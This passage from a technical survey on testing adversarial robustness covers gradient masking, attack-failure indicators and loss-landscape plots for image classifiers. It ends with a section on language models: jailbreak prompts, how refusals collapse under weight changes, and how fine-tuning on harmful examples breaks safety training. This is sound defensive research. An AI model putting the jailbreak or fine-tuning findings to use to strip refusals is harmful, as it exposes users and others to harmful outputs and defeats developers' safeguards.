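The defence aims to stop one badly fooled layer from determining the result. Without adversarial training, it reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 figure was comparable to those of the top three models on RobustBench at the time, and the CIFAR-100 figure was about five points above the best model's.

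Fort and Lakshminarayanan also showed that when they attacked the network by changing an image to raise the score of a class, the changes resembled that class instead of noise. They proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found that the defence masked its gradients. They plotted the loss along slices through the input space and saw sharp spikes where a robust model would normally have a smooth surface. Fixing the random choices, or averaging the loss over many of them, made the slices smoother, so much of the roughness came from the model drawing different noise for each image. Two almost identical images could therefore have very different losses.

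CrossMax can itself make gradients a poor guide for an attack, because the slope of the median changes abruptly whenever the ranking of the layers' scores changes. Suppose three layers score a class at 1.0, 3.0 and 3.2. The median is 3.0, and its gradient depends only on the second layer. If the attack raises that layer's score by 1.0, the median rises by just 0.2, because the third layer's score is now the median.

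An attack adapted to the defence reduced robust accuracy from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The 61.8% is lower than the original 72%, probably because the two evaluations used different versions of the model.

The first version of this attack also contained an error. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that it allowed changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the intended bound. One of the published examples reached 83/255. The accuracies of 10.9% and 13.6% come from the corrected attack. An adversarial example proves a failure only if it satisfies the threat model, so evaluators should always measure the largest pixel change in their images.

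As Fort stresses, the defence keeps some robustness when the attack respects the bound, but most of the robustness it originally appeared to have is gone. Fort also observes that correctly bounded attacks on strong versions of the defence often change what a person sees, and suggests rethinking how researchers measure robustness. This is a reasonable criticism of using the 8/255 bound to define an invisible change, but it does not justify the original result, which used the same bound.

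The case is also strong evidence that interpretable gradients do not prove robustness. In the original paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan obtained recognisable images from ordinary pretrained classifiers by building the changes from several resolutions at once. The defence also feeds several resolutions into the network, so its gradients may look meaningful for the same reason, whether or not the network is robust.

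The result is more encouraging for landscape methods. AutoAttack had given the defence a high score, but a simple plot showed that the attack was searching an erratic loss surface. The plot gave the evaluators a reason to keep testing and suggested averaging over the noise as a remedy, although it did not show that the model was vulnerable.

### Masking without an obvious cause

Boytsov and colleagues found severe gradient masking in models without the components that usually cause it. They placed a small image-denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser on attacked images for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. Every operation was differentiable, and the denoiser had a skip connection, which passes the input straight to the output and normally helps gradients flow.

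The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured on 500 images. The last attack computes gradients as if the front end were absent.

| Model with front end | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | PGD that bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| vision transformer | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| random choice among three ResNet-18s | 91% | 89% | 70% (including Square Attack) | 74% | 3% |

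For a single model, AutoAttack still gives the right answer because it includes Square Attack, which does not need gradients. This safeguard fails against the random ensemble. Square Attack keeps a change if it raises the loss, but each query may go to a different network, so a higher loss does not reliably show that the change helped. Randomness alone did not stop gradient attacks, since PGD reduced the accuracy of the same kind of ensemble without front ends to 2%. Combining randomness with the front ends deprived both types of attack of reliable information.

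The most extreme result came from an ensemble whose classifiers had already been adversarially trained at 2/255. Its accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack's attacks for randomised models plus Square Attack, but 18.2% when Boytsov and colleagues used adversarial examples generated with the front ends removed. The 90.8% figure is far above the best on the RobustBench leaderboard, which does not accept randomised models.

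Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults and found none, but they did not identify how the front end masks the gradient. One possibility is that it adds a fine ripple, for example by turning each pixel value x into x + 0.001·sin(5,000x). No pixel would change by more than about a quarter of one colour level, so the classifier would receive nearly the same image. But the slope, 1 + 5cos(5,000x), would vary between −4 and 6 and have the wrong sign at about 44% of values. A plot with widely spaced points could miss the ripple and look smooth. Finding out whether the real front ends contain anything similar would require a test at very small distances.

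Training for privacy can also cause masking. Differentially private training caps the length of each gradient and adds random noise, which limits how much any one training example can affect the network. Earlier researchers had found that PGD often failed against some networks trained this way, and concluded that the method could improve privacy and robustness together. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, repeated the experiment on MNIST. With a high cap and a lot of noise, PGD's success rate on one architecture levelled off after about ten steps and never reached 100%, but there was no plateau on a second architecture with the same settings. Boenisch and colleagues also tested the networks with gradient-free and transferred attacks, and attributed the apparent robustness to masking.

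In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found gradient masking in undefended classifiers. They trained six kinds of model to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. For a ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step of PGD on all 1,000 test images.

Mahmood and colleagues traced the zero gradients to saturation. The task is so easy that normal training makes the networks extremely confident. For one image, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which put the probability of the wrong class at about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The computed probability was zero, and so was the gradient. For a similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the probability was about 10⁻¹⁶, which was large enough for PGD to work.

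They ran Auto-PGD on the difference between the two logits to avoid the problem. The next table compares this with cross-entropy. Some models were also trained on ambiguous marks, which are artificial images close to the border between filled and empty.

| Model and training data | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
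| | logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with ambiguous marks | cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | logit difference | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

Two of the warning signs from 2018 appear under cross-entropy. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole image, so any accuracy above zero means the search failed. For the first two models, accuracy also rises at some larger bounds. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the bound, because a larger bound allows every change that a smaller one does.

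The two ResNet-20 models also show that a small gradient is poor evidence about robustness. The model trained on clear marks had zero gradients and still withstood nearly all changes of up to 16/255 under the better attack, so masking and real robustness can occur together. The model trained with ambiguous marks also had zero gradients on some images, but the better attack fooled it on every image at 4/255. A measure based on the gradient at the image would give the zero-gradient images in both models a perfect flatness score.

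A plot of the cross-entropy would be just as misleading, because saturation makes the surface around each image smooth and flat. The spikes in the ensemble defence were useful because they revealed a problem with the search. A smooth plot doesn't show that the network is robust, because it may also come from rounding or from a slice that misses the dangerous directions. The evaluator needs a successful attack or a proof to tell these causes apart.

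## Tests that tell a failed attack from a robust model

When an attack fails and there is no proof that the model is robust, an evaluator can still test the attack. The simplest tests compare it with other attacks. The evaluator can also inspect the loss surface the attack has to climb, or run the attack on a model with known errors and count how many it finds.

### Comparing attacks with one another

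The warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed can be used to check an attack. An iterative attack should beat a one-step attack, a gradient attack should beat a gradient-free one, and an unbounded attack should succeed on every image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers who test defences, explains the last check by noting that, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same flat grey, so no model can then do better than guessing.

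The guide recommends comparing attacks image by image, because a gradient attack can have a higher average success rate than a gradient-free attack and still fail on images where the gradient-free attack succeeds.

Failing a check is strong evidence that the attack is at fault, but passing is weaker evidence that the attack works, because both attacks in the comparison may be poor. FGSM and PGD can follow the same misleading gradient. Gradient-free attacks often fail on models that make random choices, so a gradient attack can beat them without being strong. An attack that succeeds when the perturbation size is unlimited may still miss a narrow region of misclassified inputs within 8/255 of the original.

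Feature Scatter, a published variant of adversarial training, satisfied almost all of these checks and still had masked gradients. In the CIFAR-10 tests of *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, its accuracy was 71.5% under FGSM, 67.5% under PGD, 67.0% under the gradient-free attack SPSA, and 0% under PGD with no bound. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy at 8/255 to 39.0%.

Designers of defenses nevertheless cite these checks as evidence that their gradients are sound. In *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) report 80.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD and offer three such checks as evidence against gradient masking, but they did not run AutoAttack. Their own results already varied with the attack's loss, with accuracy falling from 78.5% under 100 steps of PGD to 71.8% under 100 steps of C&W.

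*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a clearer counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise inside a network, and its designers had reported that it showed none of the five warning signs. Popovic and colleagues added it to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for 100 ImageNet classes. The noise raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 noise draws, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. The network still had some robustness because of its adversarial training, but the noise had not added to it.

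Some evaluators skip the checks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) includes a reply from the designers of the defence with the one-line bug, who say gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model. But a threat model limits what an attacker can know and change, and an attacker with full access to a model can still use a gradient-free attack.

An attack also has to run for long enough. The guide's test is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on an ensemble with a reported accuracy of 48%. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps reduced it further, to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. More steps then made no difference, so the attack would have passed the doubling test. But three repeats per image reduced accuracy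 to 7%, and another attack, which starts from a heavily distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced it to 5%.

Croce and Hein found similar plateaus when they ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes. The attack's loss tended to level off below the value Auto-PGD reached. A flat curve shows that a search has stopped improving, which can happen well below the maximum.

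### Five measures of gradient masking

The checks above mostly give yes-or-no answers. Carlos Gomes, the author of *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, wanted to measure how badly a network masks its gradients and proposed five metrics, each averaged over many images:

- Gradient length is ‖∇L(x)‖.
- FGSM–PGD cosine is cos(δ_FGSM, δ_PGD), where the two δ are the changes that FGSM and ten-step PGD return.
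- Linearisation error is |ẑ(x + δ) − z(x + δ)| / |z(x + δ)|. Here z is the logit of the predicted class, and ẑ is the linear prediction of z from its value and gradient at x.
- PGD collinearity is the average of cos(pᵢ, pᵢ₊₁) over the steps of an attack, where pᵢ is the change at step i.
- Robustness information is cos(∇G(x), ∇G(x′)). Here x′ is the nearby error that the DeepFool attack finds, and G is the logit of the new class minus the logit of the old one.

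Gomes computed them for three ordinary and 22 defended networks, all ResNet-18 or WideResNet-28 models for CIFAR-10. Eleven of the defences were simple, such as adversarial training with FGSM or PGD, and the other eleven came from published papers. Gomes used behavioural checks to decide which networks masked their gradients, and added a check that accuracy should not fall far between FGSM and a stronger attack. Six defended networks failed these checks. The table shows three of them, along with an ordinary network and one adversarially trained with PGD. All accuracies are at 8/255.

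| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Gradient length | FGSM–PGD cosine | Linearisation error | PGD collinearity | Robustness information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.068 | 0.06 | 3.85 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| FGSM-trained, after catastrophic overfitting | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.397 | 0.07 | 3.37 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| PGD-trained | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.020 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
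| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.022 | 0.45 | 2.97 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% | 0.021 | 0.48 | 2.01 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

When tested with FGSM alone, the FGSM-trained network looks twice as robust as the PGD-trained one, although it has no robustness. The cosine between the first gradient and the perturbation found by ten steps of PGD distinguishes the two networks. These directions roughly agree in the PGD-trained network but are almost unrelated in the FGSM-trained one.

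Gomes recommends FGSM–PGD cosine and PGD collinearity, and the full results support this. The cosine was at most 0.48 for the six masked networks and at least 0.58 for the other 16 defended ones. Collinearity was at most 0.31 for the masked networks and at least 0.43 for the others. Linearisation error also separated the groups on test images, but on training images Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation had the lowest errors of all 25 networks. The other two metrics did not separate the groups on test images. For example, Feature Scatter had a shorter gradient than several networks without masking.

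These metrics do not measure robustness. The ordinary ResNet-18 has almost the same cosine as the FGSM-trained network, because a single gradient step is a poor guide in both. The values also vary with architecture, so Gomes advises comparing a network with a robust one of the same architecture.

A high cosine can be misleading too. On model B from the first section, FGSM and PGD both follow the gentle slope away from the errors, so the cosine and the collinearity are both 1, although the model's true robust accuracy is zero. Because both metrics depend on PGD, they can detect a misleading first step only if later PGD steps correct it.

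### Six signs of a failed search

An evaluator also needs to know how to repair a weak attack. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) describe six ways a gradient attack can fail and give an automatic indicator and a fix for each.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error. | Replace the faulty operation with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. |
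| 2. Unstable predictions | The loss varies by at least 10% between the image and points very close to it. | Average the loss over random draws or nearby images. |
| 3. Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a harmless image. | Return the best image found. |
| 4. Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. | Use more steps or larger ones. |
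| 5. Transfer failure | The result fools a substitute model but not the real one. | Attack the whole defence, with a suitable loss. |
| 6. Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no bound. | Change the loss. |

The second indicator compares the loss L₀ at the image with the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at random points within a distance of 0.001. The variation is the average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|, capped at 1. It was 0.41 and 1.00 for two defences with noisy loss surfaces and at most 0.03 for the other models, so the exact threshold matters little. Because the indicator measures the loss and not its slope, it could miss a ripple that changes the loss by less than 10% but is steep enough to reverse the gradient.

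The third failure was a bug that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image on the path even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

They recommend checking the first two indicators on about ten images before running the full attack, since a broken gradient makes the rest of the run pointless. Indicators 3 to 5 are checked after the attack. If none of them is triggered and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs it on ten images with no bound on the perturbation.

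Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The table gives accuracy under the original attack, the two versions of Auto-PGD, and the attack with its failures fixed.

| Defence | Indicators triggered | Original | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| defensive distillation | 1, 6 | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only each layer's largest outputs | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
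| random image transformations | 2, 3, 4 | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| ensemble trained for diversity | 4, 6 | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| detector based on local changes in the decision | 4, 6 | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a gradient-distorting layer | 5 | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| detector with an extra "reject" class | 4, 6 | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Neither version of Auto-PGD was reliable alone. The better of the two was about as good as the repaired attack on four defences, but it left accuracy much higher than the repaired attack did on k-winners-take-all, random transformations and JPEG compression. Attacking these three effectively required changes that a standard attack does not make, such as averaging over nearby images. No indicator triggered on two evaluations that Pintor and colleagues considered sound. One tested an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy, and the other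 tested an adversarially trained network with 48%.

The sixth indicator may give false alarms. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six newer robust models. Without a perturbation bound, it failed on at least two of the ten images for every model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But when Gomes ran ordinary PGD without a bound on models from three of the same papers (by Carmon, Wu and Sehwag, each with colleagues), accuracy fell to 0%. The failures may therefore come from how Auto-PGD behaves without a bound, and they don't show that its results at 8/255 are far off.

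An attack that triggers none of the six indicators does not prove that a model is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

### Planting errors for the attack to find

Another approach is to try the attack on a model that certainly has adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a model from the defence itself, separately for each test image x:

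1. Draw many altered copies of x from well inside the allowed region, and one or more from its edge, at distance ε.
2. Pass them through the defended network up to its last layer, leaving those layers unchanged.
3. Train a new last layer that gives x and the inner copies one label and the edge copies another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this two-class model, starting from x.

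Every edge copy is an adversarial example within the threat model, so a sound attack should find one. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also run a random search that tries about as many points as the attack makes queries. If the random search does nearly as well as the attack, the test provides little evidence about the attack's strength.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations were all flawed, and 11 of those evaluations failed it. In the evaluation by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found a planted example for only 4% of images because a coding error let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example. The defence's real accuracy under attack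 also fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack code worked, but the evaluators had given it the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not reveal this error because the two-class model always labels x correctly. The other evaluated Feature Scatter, Zhang and Wang's defence. Even random search found more than 75% of the planted examples, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder. For this defence, Gomes's cosine gave a better warning than the planted examples or most of the behavioural checks.

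Moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted examples makes the test harder, because it leaves the attack a smaller target. On one defence, this lowered the scores of two weaker attacks, while a third still found every planted example. The weaker attacks had left the defence with 32.32% and 8.16% real accuracy, and the third had left it with 0.71%. But if the test is too hard, even a good attack will fail. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the result with random search.

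For a defence that detects and rejects attacked images, the test uses planted examples that the detector accepts. A second version requires the attack to trigger the detector, which shows whether the attack takes the detector into account at all.

An attack must pass this test to be trustworthy, but one that passes may still miss the model's real errors, which may be harder to reach than examples planted at random points on the edge of the allowed region. An attack that fails can still be useful. Four improved attacks failed the test even though they had greatly reduced the accuracy of the defences they targeted.

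### Plotting a slice of the loss

A plot of the loss around x can help explain why a search failed. It shows L(x + au + bv) for two fixed directions u and v, with a and b as its axes.

The choice of directions u and v determines what the plot can show. Pintor and colleagues take u from the original image to the last point of the attack. For v, an evaluator could use the change that another attack found, perhaps on a similar undefended model. Two random directions show how rough the surface is in general but little about where the errors are. On CIFAR-10, a move within a random plane typically makes at most about 2.6% as much progress in a given direction as a direct move of the same length (√(2/3072) ≈ 0.026). If the only route to an error is narrow, almost any plane will miss it. An attack that looks stuck in the plot may also be able to progress along one of the other 3,070 dimensions.

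The plot's axes should match the threat model. If every entry of u and v is +1 or −1, moving a along u and b along v changes some pixels by |a| + |b|. The allowed changes then form the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ ε, and the corners of a square plot from −ε to ε are at twice the attacker's limit. Plotting the highest wrong logit minus the correct one also helps, because very high confidence can make cross-entropy look flat. Errors begin where this difference crosses zero.

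The number of points limits how fine a feature the plot can show. The hypothetical ripple from the previous section, 0.001·sin(5,000x), repeats about 50 times between −8/255 and 8/255. A line of 41 points is too coarse to show it, and ten points per repeat would require 500. A full grid at that resolution has 250,000 points, so it makes more sense to combine a coarse grid with one fine line. Because the ripple is so shallow, it is easier to see in the slope between neighbouring points than in the loss.

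If the model makes random choices, the evaluator should first fix them and then average over many draws. Any roughness that remains after fixing them has another cause. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that a significant local minimum remained in the ensemble defence. If the loss at one point has a standard deviation of 0.5 between draws, averaging 100 draws still leaves a standard error of 0.05, so smaller bumps may be noise. Using the same draws at every point removes much of this noise.

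One image may not be typical, so Gomes plotted the mean and standard deviation of the loss over several images along the gradient direction. In ordinary networks the loss rose quickly and stayed high, while in robust ones it rose only a little. In masked networks it rose sharply near the image and then fell, which explains why a full FGSM step overshot the points that the network misclassified.

### A procedure from threat model to report

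Together, these tests suggest an order of work:

1. State the threat model, including what counts as an error if the model makes random choices. All later results hold only for this threat model.
2. Run the designers' attack and the behavioural checks. A violation shows that the search is failing, while a pass only justifies going on to the next step.
3. On a few images, compute the early indicators and the FGSM–PGD cosine, and plot some slices. These can locate a fault but are not evidence of robustness.
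4. Repair the attack and repeat until more steps and restarts no longer help. Any valid adversarial example lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy, even if some indicators are still active.
5. Plant adversarial examples. If the attack misses them, its failures on the real model mean little.
6. Add a gradient-free attack and one that transfers examples from a similar model. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.
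7. Report accuracy at several budgets, together with the attack settings, the code and any proven lower bound.

Suppose a defence adds random noise to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network has 42% robust accuracy at 8/255 without the noise, and the designers report 68% with it. An evaluator takes 1,000 test images and counts an image as broken if the model mislabels the altered version on more than half of 100 new noise draws.

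| Test | Result | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD and Square Attack | 74%, 68% and 71% accuracy | No violation, but all three may be weak. |
| PGD with no bound | 4% accuracy | The search fails even where errors must exist. |
| Variation of nearby losses | 0.35 | Noise may be hiding the slope. |
| Slices with one draw and with 100 | spiky, then smooth | Averaging gradients should help. |
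| PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws per step, five starts | 41% accuracy | Robust accuracy is at most 41%. |
| The same with 400 steps | 41% accuracy | More steps no longer help this attack. |
| Planted examples found by the original attack, the repaired attack and random search | 30%, 97% and 10% | The repaired attack can find errors that the original missed. |
| Worst result for each image over all attacks | 40% accuracy | Robust accuracy is at most 40%. |

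The evaluator can report that the noise gives no visible benefit, since 40% is close to the 42% without it, but the 40% is still an upper bound.

The diagnostic steps take little compute. FGSM–PGD cosine needs about 11 gradients per image, and the variation test needs 101 loss values for each of ten images. The repaired attack needs far more compute, up to 200 × 20 × 5 = 20,000 gradients per image. By comparison, Xie and colleagues count 4,900 steps for AutoAttack.

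For conventional adversarially trained models, evaluation can be much faster than with AutoAttack. The single attack by Xie and colleagues came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy on all 29 leading models they tested, in about 3% of the time. Combining it with a targeted version of Auto-PGD gave slightly lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on every model, in a quarter of the time. But both attacks use gradients, and the pair leaves out Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that revealed the weakness of Boytsov and colleagues' single models with denoising front ends. The pair is therefore a riskier choice for an unfamiliar defence.

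### Accuracy across budgets and formal certificates

Testing at a single value of ε can hide large differences between models, as it did with Durgule's two robust networks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting accuracy against ε until accuracy reaches zero. The curve also helps check the attack, since any rise in accuracy as ε grows suggests that the attack is failing.

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, reduce such a curve to one number, the adversarial hypervolume. They attack each image at ten equally spaced budgets up to ε. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct one of m classes, the score at each budget is

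max(0, 1 + log p / log m),

and the hypervolume is approximately the average of the ten scores. It is 1 for a model that stays certain of the right answer and 0 for one that does no better than an even guess.

The hypervolume can rank models differently from robust accuracy. Guo and colleagues list 72.35% accuracy under attack and a hypervolume of 0.702 for a WideResNet by Wang and colleagues, and 60.27% and 0.750 for one by Sehwag and colleagues. They suggest that stronger models may be less confident. But rescaling the logits also changes the hypervolume. Suppose a ten-class model keeps the right label for an image at every budget, with p = 0.4. Its score for that image is about 0.60, and multiplying the logits by a large constant raises the score to almost 1 without changing any decision. Rescaling does not change true robust accuracy at any budget. Estimates of both measures still depend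 on the attack, and Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that PGD finds the worst change.

Certificates, the proofs that give a lower bound on robust accuracy, avoid this dependence, and gradient masking cannot affect a valid proof. But most proof methods work only on networks designed for them, and exact verification is often too slow even for modestly sized networks. In the imagined example, the evaluator has no certificate, so the proven lower bound is zero. A certificate also covers only the images checked, so even a certified model's robustness on new data is a statistical estimate, like ordinary test accuracy.

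## Landscape measures for language models

The methods covered so far were developed for image classifiers, which take a list of numbers and return one label that is easy to check. Large language models take text, and their answers vary between runs. Researchers have begun to measure landscapes for these models too, mostly to study whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests still refuses after someone changes its weights or uses a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusal.

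### How text changes the evaluation

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can swap one token for another but cannot change a token by a small amount such as 8/255, so a threat model for text must limit something else, such as the number of added tokens or the number of queries. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, far too many to try.

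Gradients still exist, because the model turns each token into a vector and the loss varies smoothly with that vector. But most vectors do not correspond to any token, so an attacker may be unable to reach a high point of this landscape with real text. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap in attacks on process reward models, which score the steps of a written solution to a maths problem. For the smallest model tested, adding one freely chosen vector to flawed solutions raised the score substantially, while a comparably strong effect required about 100 real tokens.

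The output is also random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software draws one, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. If none of n independent samples is harmful, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a harmful answer is about 3/n. After 100 harmless samples, the probability could still be 3%, and at that rate an attacker who asks 100 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

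Finally, evaluators have to judge whether an answer is harmful. They often search it for refusal phrases or ask another language model, and both methods produce errors. Reports of failed text attacks should therefore give the number of samples per prompt, the sampling settings, the length limit, the judge, the number of queries, and what the attacker knew about the defence. Without these details, a success rate of zero may only mean that the evaluator drew one sample or used a judge that missed harmful answers.

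### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, examined how refusals change when the weights change. They took four chat models with public weights (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion weights) and computed

f(α) = S(θ + αd).

Here θ is the model's weights, d is a random direction scaled so that α = 0.1 changes each layer by a tenth of its size, and S is the percentage of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. S was measured at each point by sending the model 80 harmful requests and counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker.

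S stayed low near the original weights and then rose almost vertically. Peng and colleagues call the low region the safety basin. Accuracy on general knowledge questions, by contrast, fell gradually with distance from the original weights.

The height of this landscape is an attack success rate, so the plot has the weaknesses of the attack and the judge used to measure it. For example, a version of Llama 2 without safety training sometimes repeated its instructions, and the phrase search counted the repetition as a refusal. The 80 requests are also plain, with no attempt to get around the refusal.

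The landscape looked different with jailbreak prompts. Four of six published prompts that were supposed to work on Llama 2 did, but some nearby weight settings were much safer than the original, so the prompts seem to depend on the exact weights. Peng and colleagues mention randomly changing the weights before each answer as a simple defence, but note that an attacker could look for prompts that work on several altered copies at once. Evaluators found the same weakness in randomised image defences.

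To summarise the basin in one number, Peng and colleagues define the VISAGE score as

VISAGE = average over α of [100 − S(α)], where S(α) < 100,

with α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 and the result averaged over three random directions. Higher scores mean that more of the nearby models refuse.

The condition S(α) < 100 affects what the score measures. Suppose two models refuse everything inside their basins and nothing outside, and the basins extend to α = 0.4 and α = 0.1. If every point counts, the scores are 80 and 20. If the condition excludes points where a model refuses nothing, as the formula implies, both score 100. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work, but later users describe VISAGE as a volume.

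The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's request. Removing it lowered the score of one Mistral version from 74.1 to 20.8 with no change to the weights. In Peng and colleagues' results, a newer Mistral version's score fell from 82.0 to 73.7 with Llama 2's system prompt, an exception to their conclusion that this prompt improves safety in every model.

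### Directions that leave the basin sooner

Random directions may miss the ones that most affect safety. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two directions in Llama 2's weights. The alignment direction runs from the version without safety training to the version with it. The harmful direction is the one in which fine-tuning (further training) on harmful examples moves the weights. The model stayed safe over a long distance along the alignment direction but quickly became unsafe along the harmful one. They call this shape a narrow safety basin.

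They attribute the danger to movement at right angles to the alignment direction, because the harmful direction had a cosine of only about 0.0006 with it. Such movement is not dangerous in itself, since almost any two directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Their own random directions had a cosine of about 0.008 with the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found that models stayed safe over a considerable distance along random directions. The direct measurement along the harmful direction is better evidence, and it matches the finding for images that little can be learned about the most dangerous direction from random ones.

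Yang and colleagues' method, AsFT, penalises weight changes at right angles to the alignment direction during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on sets of 1,000 examples, of which up to 20% were harmful. With AsFT, the models gave unsafe answers to an average of 4.1% of harmful requests, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on the intended task was about the same. AsFT could protect a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, but it offers no protection once an attacker has the weights, because the attacker can train without the penalty.

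### What VISAGE adds to a success rate

Peng and colleagues propose VISAGE to predict how easily fine-tuning will break a model's refusals. Their evidence comes from two models. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna scored 73.3 (or 77.4 in another of their tables). After fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, the attack success rates were 85.2% for Llama 2 and 89.2% for Vicuna, and after 100 examples they were 95.4% and 96.7%. Llama 2, which had the higher score, remained slightly safer. But it also had the lower attack success rate before fine-tuning, at 0.2% against 2.5%, so that rate would have supported the same prediction.

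In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used VISAGE to measure damage from harmless data. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, selected for medium-sized gradients, for large gradients, or at random.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen 2.5 7B: VISAGE | Qwen 2.5 7B: attack success | Llama 3.1 8B: VISAGE | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success |
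|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| random choice | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| large gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

VISAGE and the attack success rate give the same ranking within each model but sometimes disagree between models. For example, after training on medium gradients, Llama has the lower VISAGE score but also the lower success rate. This disagreement is hard to interpret because the range of α was chosen separately for each model.

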